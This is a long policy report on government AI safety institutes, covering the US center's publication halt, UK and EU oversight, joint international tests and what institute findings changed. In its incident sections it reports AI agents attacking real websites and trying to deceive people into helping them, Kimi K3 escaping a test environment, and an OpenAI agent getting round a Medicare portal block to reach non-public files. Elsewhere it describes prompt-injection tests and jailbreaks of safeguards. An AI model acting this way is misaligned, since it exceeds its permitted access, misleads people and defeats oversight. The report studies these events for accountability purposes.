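On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as members. The force reports to the president and Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

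The force has 120 days to submit recommendations, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027. Clayton wants companies to report incidents quickly and is considering making this mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said the government told Anthropic to help the affected bodies fix their systems after the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing.

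The administration has not explained how the center will relate to the force. The three officials who are due to move would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, neither of whom is among the force's announced leaders. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center but issued a statement that mentioned the force. Clayton will need technical staff if he wants to judge companies' incident reports. The center could become that staff, or it could become one of several bodies that the force consults.

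Private bodies may take on some of the oversight instead. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on a meeting between AI companies and US officials about the September accord. The companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. According to the White House, an independent committee will judge whether the companies keep to the accord, and they want it to meet by 31 January 2027.

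### Whether closeness to the president helps

Some people told the Associated Press that moving the center's officials closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said in October that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Britain offers some support for this view, since UK AISI's former chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, and the institute has more influence in its government than the American center has in Washington.

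Critics worry that the White House will politicise the center's work and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows a wish to treat model safety as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. However, the force includes Ferguson, whose agency enforces consumer protection law.

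The evidence so far favours the critics, but it covers only a few months. If the October report is right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to run the center in June, when the government restricted two Anthropic models with little apparent regard for the center's tests. The center's appropriation is still $10 million. Supporters of the move could reply that a budget takes more than a year to change, and that having two part-time managers in the White House is not the same as having the center's own officials there.

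There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. There is much more evidence of muting.

### The halt in American publication

Within a week of announcing the center's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the page about them from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to the center's home page, and that the reason was unclear. A month later, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had instructed the center to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order.

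The same article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order, which Trump had signed on 2 June. The center could still test models and share results within the government.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not mention the center. The agencies in charge of the new classified cyber tests only have to consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling the public. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

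According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the White House met the order's 1 August deadline for designing a voluntary testing framework but did not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. In November, the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing. Either the halt has continued after the stated reason for it ended, or officials do not consider the order fully implemented.

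The halt was only partial. On 23 July the center's website carried *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The two institutes updated the page on 12 August.

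This exception may have been easy for the White House to accept. The assessment showed a Chinese model well behind its American competitors, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. UK AISI could also have published the results without the center. The public is therefore mainly missing assessments of American models, the ones the center has access to before release.

It may also be missing some findings on Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan told the center to publish, "as appropriate", its checks of whether these models repeat Communist Party positions. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited reports that the center's latest evaluations no longer covered this. The Kimi K3 assessment is consistent with those reports, since it covers only cyberattacks. But the institutes called it preliminary and said that the model's hosting had limited their tests, so the omission is weak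 evidence that the center's superiors ordered it.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publishing

Security officials have a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. If an assessment ranks models by how well they break into networks, criminals can use the ranking to choose a model, even if the assessment gives no details of how testers got past a safeguard. Results that rely on secret information about weapons cannot be published at all.

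This argument is stronger for methods and details than for headline results. The Kimi K3 assessment reported how far the model got through an attack without explaining how to carry one out. Five Democratic senators proposed a similar division on 3 August, when they asked the administration to explain its restrictions on AI models in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that customers who see American models disappear through a "black-box" process may switch to Chinese ones.

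Publication also has practical uses. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter that the center's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Other researchers can also build on published tests and point out errors in them.

Congress could pass a law requiring the center to publish, but a 2026 Pentagon case shows that such a duty doesn't guarantee public access. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reviews new weapons, must by law put annual reports online. But Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office moved them to a site that only holders of a Defense Department card can open. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to piece together a profile of American weaknesses. The department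 had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

A legal duty did not keep the Pentagon's reports public, but members of Congress could cite that specific duty when they demanded an explanation. The center has no such duty, and H.R. 9363 would not create one.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also wants a statute. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for Congress to authorize the center to carry out the administration's AI priorities and to protect its current mission from "political turnover". Such a law would protect the center more from the next president than from the current one.

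### Questions from Congress

Budd wrote to the administration on 26 June, asking it to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. He addressed the letter to Kratsios and Cairncross and only sent Lutnick a copy, which suggests he thought the decision lay with the White House.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick in writing to justify blocking the assessments, removing the documents about testing agreements and replacing two directors. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested a reply by 1 September.

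The administration could ignore these letters without penalty because they came from individual members. A congressional committee can subpoena documents, but the majority party normally controls that power. Once the Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to use it to seek the answers Khanna requested. The White House could still resist by claiming executive privilege, though its claim would be stronger for advice from the president's staff than for a test report by NIST scientists.

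Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office to examine the center, and the Commerce Department's inspector general can open an investigation. Neither office is known to have reported on the halt.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that Cairncross's office had nevertheless declined to produce key documents. The framework governs how the government gets access to unreleased models, so keeping it secret prevents the public from judging the process as well as the results.

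### What Britain publishes

No law requires UK AISI to publish anything. In practice, the institute makes most publication decisions itself, but ministers have the final say, and a developer may have some influence under its access agreement. The institute withholds details that would help attackers, results that draw on classified information, and companies' trade secrets.

The AI Security Institute has become more open about which models it tests. When it published its first results in May 2024, it used colours in place of the models' names. In 2026 it named Claude Mythos, and that July it also published cyber results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had chosen as candidates for the most capable downloadable model at the time of their release. Downloadable models are the easiest to report on, because the institute can test the next one without the developer's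 goodwill.

Outsiders see only the results that UK AISI or its ministers choose to release. If the institute tested ten unreleased models and published reports on six, readers could not tell whether the other four results were unremarkable, showed that a model was dangerous, or would embarrass a company. A list of every model tested, with dates, would show which reports were missing without disclosing any findings.

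Members of the public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial harm, and the Information Commissioner can overrule it. Ministers can veto the commissioner's decision but rarely do.

### Who checks UK AISI and the EU AI Office

Parliament holds UK AISI to account through its parent department. The 2025-26 annual report and accounts of the science department, DSIT, cover the institute's last full financial year there. The department's most senior official is personally responsible to Parliament for the spending, and the National Audit Office checks the accounts. But the institute's £66 million was less than 1% of the department's budget, and auditors checking accounts assess whether the department spent the money as Parliament intended, not whether the institute's tests were any good.

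The National Audit Office can also examine whether a programme gives value for money, but it is not known to have done so for UK AISI. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 will make its record harder to follow, because its spending and results will appear in another department's reports.

Select committees of MPs can question ministers and officials about the institute's work. One such exchange led to the September 2026 letter in which UK AISI revealed that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1. However, officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so a director could not easily voice disagreement with a minister. Most committees also cannot see classified results. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material from the intelligence agencies, but it would cover UK AISI only if the prime minister agreed to add the institute to its remit.

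The EU AI Office faces more formal checks because it has more power. The European Parliament can question commissioners and, with a two-thirds majority, force the whole Commission to resign. The European Court of Auditors examines spending, and the European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration, but its recommendations are not binding. The AI Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the office works well and has enough powers and resources. The Commission will therefore be judging part of itself, but it must send its report to the Parliament and the member states.

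Companies can challenge the European Commission's decisions in court more easily than the public can. A developer can ask the courts to cancel a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient has little chance of success, because the AI Act gives the Commission wide discretion over whether to act and the courts rarely hear challenges from people whom a decision does not directly affect.

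The scientific panel could partly make up for this, because the Commission would find inaction harder to defend after a formal alert from its own experts. The panel advises the office but does not audit it, so the panel could miss a badly designed test.

### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute later disclosed that it had found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Eastern Eye describes the runs as 122 AI systems, but a single model can account for many runs.

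The agents were supposed to solve security puzzles by attacking simulated targets. Some targeted real websites instead, and some tried to deceive people into helping them. None of the attempts caused real-world harm, according to Eastern Eye. The institute admitted that it should not have given the agents unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It stopped some of its testing, suspended further tests of Anthropic's Mythos and tightened its controls.

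The disclosure counts in UK AISI's favour because the institute released embarrassing figures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It also shows why testers need to read the full record of a run. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final answer can make a task look correctly solved when the agent made a serious mistake along the way. An agent that solved its puzzle after leaving the simulation could pass such a check.

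UK AISI reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, neither of which inspects the safety of AI tests. The cyber centre gives advice, often works with the institute as a partner and cannot impose penalties. The commissioner can investigate and impose fines, but only for breaches of information law, such as the misuse of personal data. No outside body had to approve the tests beforehand, and none has a clear duty to check that the new controls work.

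Britain has faced this problem before, in animal disease research. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that a government-funded laboratory shared with a vaccine company. The environment department licensed and inspected work at the site and was also a major customer of the laboratory. After an independent review, the government gave the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no stake in the research. Unlike in work with viruses, the danger in AI tests depends on the model and the test as much as on the building, so an inspector would need to understand the AI agents, and most British officials with that knowledge are at UK AISI.

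Khanna's letter describes how Kimi K3 got out of another tester's environment and onto the open internet in August. The EU AI Office could face the same risk, since its rules allow it to run demanding tests on models with their safeguards removed. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents but does not require the Commission to report those that occur in tests it runs itself.

Britain could close part of this gap with the incident-reporting rule that ministers plan to add to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A rule covering everyone who runs a frontier model would have required UK AISI to report its July tests, but one covering only companies would not. By October, ministers had not said which they would choose.

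## Small institutes and shared testing between countries

An institute without early access to models can still test any model that is on sale or free to download. It can check whether safeguards work in the country's own languages, examine the AI products its government buys, write guidance for companies, and use free software such as Inspect. But it can rarely warn ministers about a model before release.

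A small team also has to decide what to leave out. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under this approach, testers run a quick test first and go deeper only if they find signs of a problem. For example, a tax office choosing a chatbot for the public could decide whether to buy it after asking it a few hundred questions in the national language. The office would learn very little from a simulated 32-step cyberattack.

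### How the smaller institutes work

Japan and France built their institutes mainly to coordinate bodies they already had. In Japan, a council of ministries and agencies oversees the institute, and a secretariat does the daily work. The institute mainly produces documents, including two guides published in September 2024, one on what a safety evaluation should cover and one on red-teaming. It has also compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with the American risk management framework, which helps companies that have to follow both. The institute had planned to leave developing tests to its partners, but it ran its own Japanese-language test for the Network's second exercise.

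The French institute, INESIA, links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. It has supplied a cybersecurity benchmark and agent tasks for international tests. INESIA was quick to set up because its experts already worked at these organisations, but their other work there may take priority at busy times.

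Singapore and South Korea put their institutes inside research organisations, and both do hands-on testing. Singapore's institute has helped lead all three of the International Network's joint tests, using Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues for testing a complete product in the setting where people will use it. A bank's chatbot, for example, includes filters and documents that change what the underlying model does. South Korea's institute has studied how model size and settings affect the safety of AI agents, and found that larger models generally did better, with one unexplained exception.

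In Canada, the innovation ministry (ISED) runs the institute, the National Research Council carries out projects for the government, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics who propose their own. This split gives academics some distance from ministers, though officials may wait longer for answers to their own questions. CIFAR's grants have supported work on helping courts deal with AI-generated evidence. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would keep dangerous test questions and jailbreaks secret.

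India's institute has a hub in a government programme and "spokes" in universities and companies. In 2025 the programme chose projects on deepfake detection, gender bias in language models for agriculture, and tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems. Most of this work has little to do with frontier models, but it addresses harms that Indian users already face.

Australia took part in joint tests before its institute opened in 2026. Researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, contributed to the second joint test, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). One of the institute's first products was a contribution to the Network's guidance on automated tests, which the department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents to Australian readers.

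China has no single state institute. Since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is separate from the older Chinese AI Safety Network, has acted as a counterpart to foreign institutes. Its members include universities and research bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They publish tests and risk frameworks under their own names, so it is hard to attribute much beyond meetings to the association itself.

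### The three joint tests

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India and China are not members. The Network has published three joint tests, all mainly about testing methods.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
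| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models as agents for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, academic questions | Harmful requests and jailbreaks; hacking tasks | Agent tasks involving fraud and private data; hacking puzzles |

In the first test, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. The US team measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporean team 89.9%, although both used the same eight worked examples in their prompts (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

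The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer from its text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If each institute had tested a different model, the original gap could have been mistaken for a real difference between the models.

On the reading test, the model scored 82.7% when the Americans tested it, 77.5% for the Singaporeans and 73.3% for the British, on a measure that combines precision and completeness. The American team had made the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the others used basic ones. No correction could remove the disagreement, because none of the scores is wrong. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which matters when testing for dangerous abilities, and the others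 are closer to what a casual user would get.

The second test covered safeguards in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third AI model graded the answers, and human annotators at the participating institutes checked its grades.

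Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. In Kiswahili, Cantonese and several other languages, some failures were easy to miss because the models began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Answers in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite.

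*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that the AI grader disagreed with the human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15.0%). Japanese has far more training text than Telugu, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the disagreement. Korea AISI says the exercise's main lessons include that grading is subjective and translation is imperfect.

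**Agents with simulated tools.** In the third test, Seah, Zheng and colleagues gave AI agents 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email and file access (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A third kind was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

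On average, the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an agent failed some harmless tasks if it could not operate the tools. Lack of ability can also make an agent seem safer. Canada's team found that hidden instructions in Farsi were less likely than English ones to hijack an agent, apparently because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

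The two AI graders disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, for example passing an agent that had begun a criminal task and then paused to ask a question.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely improved its success. Running ten attempts per puzzle instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty.

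Faults in the tests mattered more. The testers found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or blocked downloads, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have worked around such faults, but a government that saw only the final score would underestimate these models' abilities.

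Even the published report contains a slip of this kind. Its detailed analysis shows that more random output made Model E perform worse and hardly affected Model F, but its list of key findings swaps the two models.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues classified each member's role in the three tests. The institutes that led the tests also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no recorded model runs in any test. Both translated material and analysed answers. Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, and Singapore then ran and scored those tasks with its own methods.

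The researchers argue that a country in this position can contribute to an evaluation but cannot conduct one. Kenya's institute now has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the researchers found no public record of dedicated computing resources. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

The first exercise showed that small differences in software can change a score by several points. Having one institute run all the tests keeps these differences from distorting comparisons between languages, but a mistake by that institute affects every country's results. The second exercise limited this risk by having Japan and Australia repeat part of the work, which takes much less effort than having every member run everything.

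Wealth alone does not explain the division of labour, since Canada's role was close to Kenya's. It is unclear whether either country wanted to do more. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so Canada or Kenya could have run models that the reports do not mention.

By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint test after July 2025. The gap matters especially for small institutes, because joint tests give them practice with methods and tools they might not develop alone.

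### From joint tests to written guidance

The United States was the Network's first chair but did not take part in the third test, although the other members used the US center's version of one hacking benchmark. In December 2025 the group met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The hey.paris blogger suspects that members dropped "safety" to keep the United States involved. This is a guess, though it would fit with the renaming of the US center six months earlier.

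The United States has remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would use the Network's discussions to advocate for both US interests and rigorous measurement. It also noted that the emerging consensus reflected much of its own work.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points in that consensus. These include that testers should state in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Few researchers would object to any of this. Members had more trouble agreeing on what to keep secret and how to test whole products.

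The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, presented its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). It wrote the document for outside evaluators and built on an American one, NIST AI 800-2. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and finding faults in the logs. Small governments could use it in contracts with private testers to buy comparable tests without employing many specialists, but nobody checks whether testers follow it.

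### Whether one country can rely on another's tests

Governments already share safety testing for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and standards of good practice. National inspectors check the laboratories. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical, so countries can share data even if they disagree about acceptable risk.

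AI testers have begun to agree on methods, but they have no comparable system of inspections. A foreign government therefore has to examine the evidence itself, and secrecy often prevents this. In the first joint test, the teams found the fault behind the mathematics scores only because they could read each other's code and transcripts. If an institute shares only its conclusion about an unreleased model, its partners cannot find that kind of mistake.

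Close allies such as Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange secret intelligence, and could in principle exchange classified test results. Kenya or Singapore would probably receive less. Even between allies, an institute may need a developer's permission to share what it learned under a voluntary agreement.

Some findings apply abroad better than others. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is a danger in every country that uses the software, so a good British test of this ability is also useful in Canberra or Nairobi. Safeguards depend more on language. In the third joint test, one agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, while the other passed 24.4% and 20.5%. Because the gap differed between the models, a government could not estimate the Farsi score by subtracting a fixed number of points from the English one.

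Testers' interests affect what they test. A third country may want to check the US center's comparisons of American and Chinese models before choosing a supplier. This is fairly easy if the model is free to download, since any competent institute can repeat the test, but much harder if the developer shares the model with only two governments. Testers can also leave out a risk without meaning to mislead. Kenya, for example, added tasks about fraud that matters locally to a test that others had designed.

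A small country could sensibly rely on large institutes to test for dangerous capabilities, asking for enough detail to check their methods, and do its own tests of how models perform in local languages and public services. It would still depend on others for early warnings about unreleased models.

### The Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block and reached both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

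The damage was small. OpenAI said its agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. The agent's visits to three other Australian websites appeared normal. But OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

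Australia's institute could hardly have prevented the Medicare break-in, because it has no legal power to demand a model and the agent was working for OpenAI itself. The joint test of July 2025, in which Australia took part, would probably have missed the problem too. Its tasks involved criminal requests, hidden instructions and careless handling of data. In the Medicare case, the request was harmless, nobody tampered with the website, and the agent broke in because it had been denied an answer. Testers could easily add such a task by giving an agent a routine question, blocking the page that holds the answer, and recording what the agent does next.

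A small institute could also help after an incident by explaining an agent's logs to officials or reproducing the agent's behaviour in a safe copy of the website. In the Medicare case, the government set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation. Some of the trouble came from delays in Canberra, which emails and texts reveal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

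Ministers then planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. They wanted stricter reporting duties and tougher penalties. The taskforce would also examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, which government sources thought unlikely. A reporting duty would address the twelve-week delay more directly than any test, but only if the developer notices what its agent has done.

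### Britain's offer

Around the end of November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives no terms, such as which countries would be included, who would pay, or whether partners would see results from unreleased models.

Methods and people are the easiest things to share. British specialists could help a partner build a practice network, or run a downloadable model while local experts write the prompts and judge the answers. This would suit a country like Kenya, which has contributed tasks and language skills but has no recorded model runs in the joint tests. But it would soon strain the British institute's capacity. If six countries each borrowed two specialists, they would take up about an eighth of its technical staff.

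Australia already has researchers who can run tests, so it would gain more from early warnings. Britain would find these hardest to promise, because its own access to unreleased models is not guaranteed. It could still ask developers to let it share serious findings with the governments of countries where they sell their models. Developers might agree to this more readily than to giving ten more institutes the models themselves.

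Burnham made the offer while preparing for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and developers to report incidents quickly. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, so other governments may see the proposals before any test results.

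## What institutes' findings have changed

By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but an evaluation has an effect only if somebody acts on the result. Outsiders can check for four kinds of effect.

| Effect | Evidence for it | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw fixed | The developer confirms that an institute reported the flaw and that a fix followed | The developer's own testers or outside hackers would have found it |
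| A release delayed or altered | The developer changes a launch date or a safeguard and gives the institute's findings as a reason | The developer's own tests, commercial timing, pressure from a government |
| A government decision changed | Officials cite the findings, and the decision departs from earlier plans | A public incident, lobbying, a change of minister |
| A method adopted by others | Other testers use the institute's software, tests or guidance | They would have used a free alternative or built their own |

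An institute's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, so any claim of effect depends partly on a guess about who else would have found the same thing, and when.

### Flaws fixed

One of the best documented fixes followed testing by the US center. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and a computer for its user. The center had early access and later found two security flaws in the released version, which it combined with a method of hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI described the case that September and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

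Without the center, the flaws would probably have stayed open longer in a product people were already using. Someone else might have found them, since OpenAI pays outside researchers to report security problems. But the attack required both conventional hacking and an understanding of how AI agents go wrong, and few people then had both skills.

Anthropic gave a similar account in the same month. It had let both institutes attack the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons. The testers found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic said it had responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. A redesign is more useful than a patch if it also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet. The institutes were again not the only testers, since participants in a public contest in February 2025 had broken through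 an earlier version of the filters.

UK AISI has the longer list of findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-release tests, citing the annual report of the science department, which ran the institute at the time. AI minister Kanishka Narayan says in the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models come into wide use. Both claims come from the government, which runs the institute. Developers have confirmed parts of them, but not the total number of vulnerabilities.

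The time it takes to break a safeguard is a better measure of its strength than the number of breaks. UK AISI's first trends report, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. In the earlier model, the institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request of that kind. In the later model, they took more than seven hours. The institute's reports may have contributed to the improvement, but developers were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons as their models became more capable.

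The improvement has limits. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Even after a developer fixes every reported flaw, a skilled attacker may still be able to break the model within a few hours.

### What the system cards list

In July 2026, Transformer compared two of the latest system cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's joint card for Mythos and Fable. They credited UK AISI with finding several flaws but didn't credit the US center with finding any. The developers' accounts from 2025 give a different impression.

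| Document | Findings from UK AISI | Findings from the US center |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account, September 2025 | More than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse | Two flaws in ChatGPT agent |
| Anthropic's account, September 2025 | Weaknesses in its filters, found with the US center | Weaknesses in its filters, found with UK AISI |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, according to Transformer | Multiple vulnerabilities | None |
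| Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer | Multiple vulnerabilities | None |

The 2025 accounts show that the center could find serious flaws and that both companies were willing to say so publicly. A lack of skill is therefore unlikely to explain its absence from the 2026 cards. The center may have had too few staff, or its leadership may have been too unsettled, in a year when it had three heads in four months.

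The cards also leave out much of what a tester does. Developers write them for launch, so flaws that testers find later, like those in ChatGPT agent, would normally not appear. A card may also omit classified results. And if the center finds that a model can break into a network, it has measured a capability, so there is no faulty safeguard to list. UK AISI has a team dedicated to breaking safeguards, so it will usually have more safeguard flaws listed than the center.

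The 2026 cards come from two competing companies and show the same difference between the institutes, so the difference is probably real. It is evidence of who found flaws in safeguards before two launches, but it doesn't tell us much about which institute's work mattered more overall. The companies may also not have fixed every flaw the cards list.

### Releases delayed or altered

Institutes' findings have almost certainly changed some releases. UK AISI sent OpenAI reports on biological misuse while the company was preparing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI said some of the reports led to technical fixes. The released versions were probably harder to misuse as a result, although OpenAI's own testers were working on the same safeguards.

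No developer appears to have publicly given an institute's findings as its reason for postponing a launch. In the best-known case of restraint, Anthropic made its own decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. It announced the decision six days before UK AISI published its results. The institute already had access to the model, so its private findings could have played a part, but Anthropic had reason to worry without them.

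The same is true of Anthropic's delays in November 2026. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had postponed the release of one model and put off the main training of another by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He presented this as the company's choice. Anthropic was also under pressure from its staff. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

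Fixes are common and delays uncommon, perhaps because a fix sets a company back less. Repairing ChatGPT agent took OpenAI a day. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An institute without binding power can easily persuade a company to make a quick fix that also protects its customers, but it would need far more influence to persuade the company to give up its lead.

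*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a British parliamentary inquiry by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, takes a similar view. It calls UK AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company and the public testers disagree about a model's safety. No such disagreement over a launch seems to have become public, so outsiders don't know how one would be resolved.

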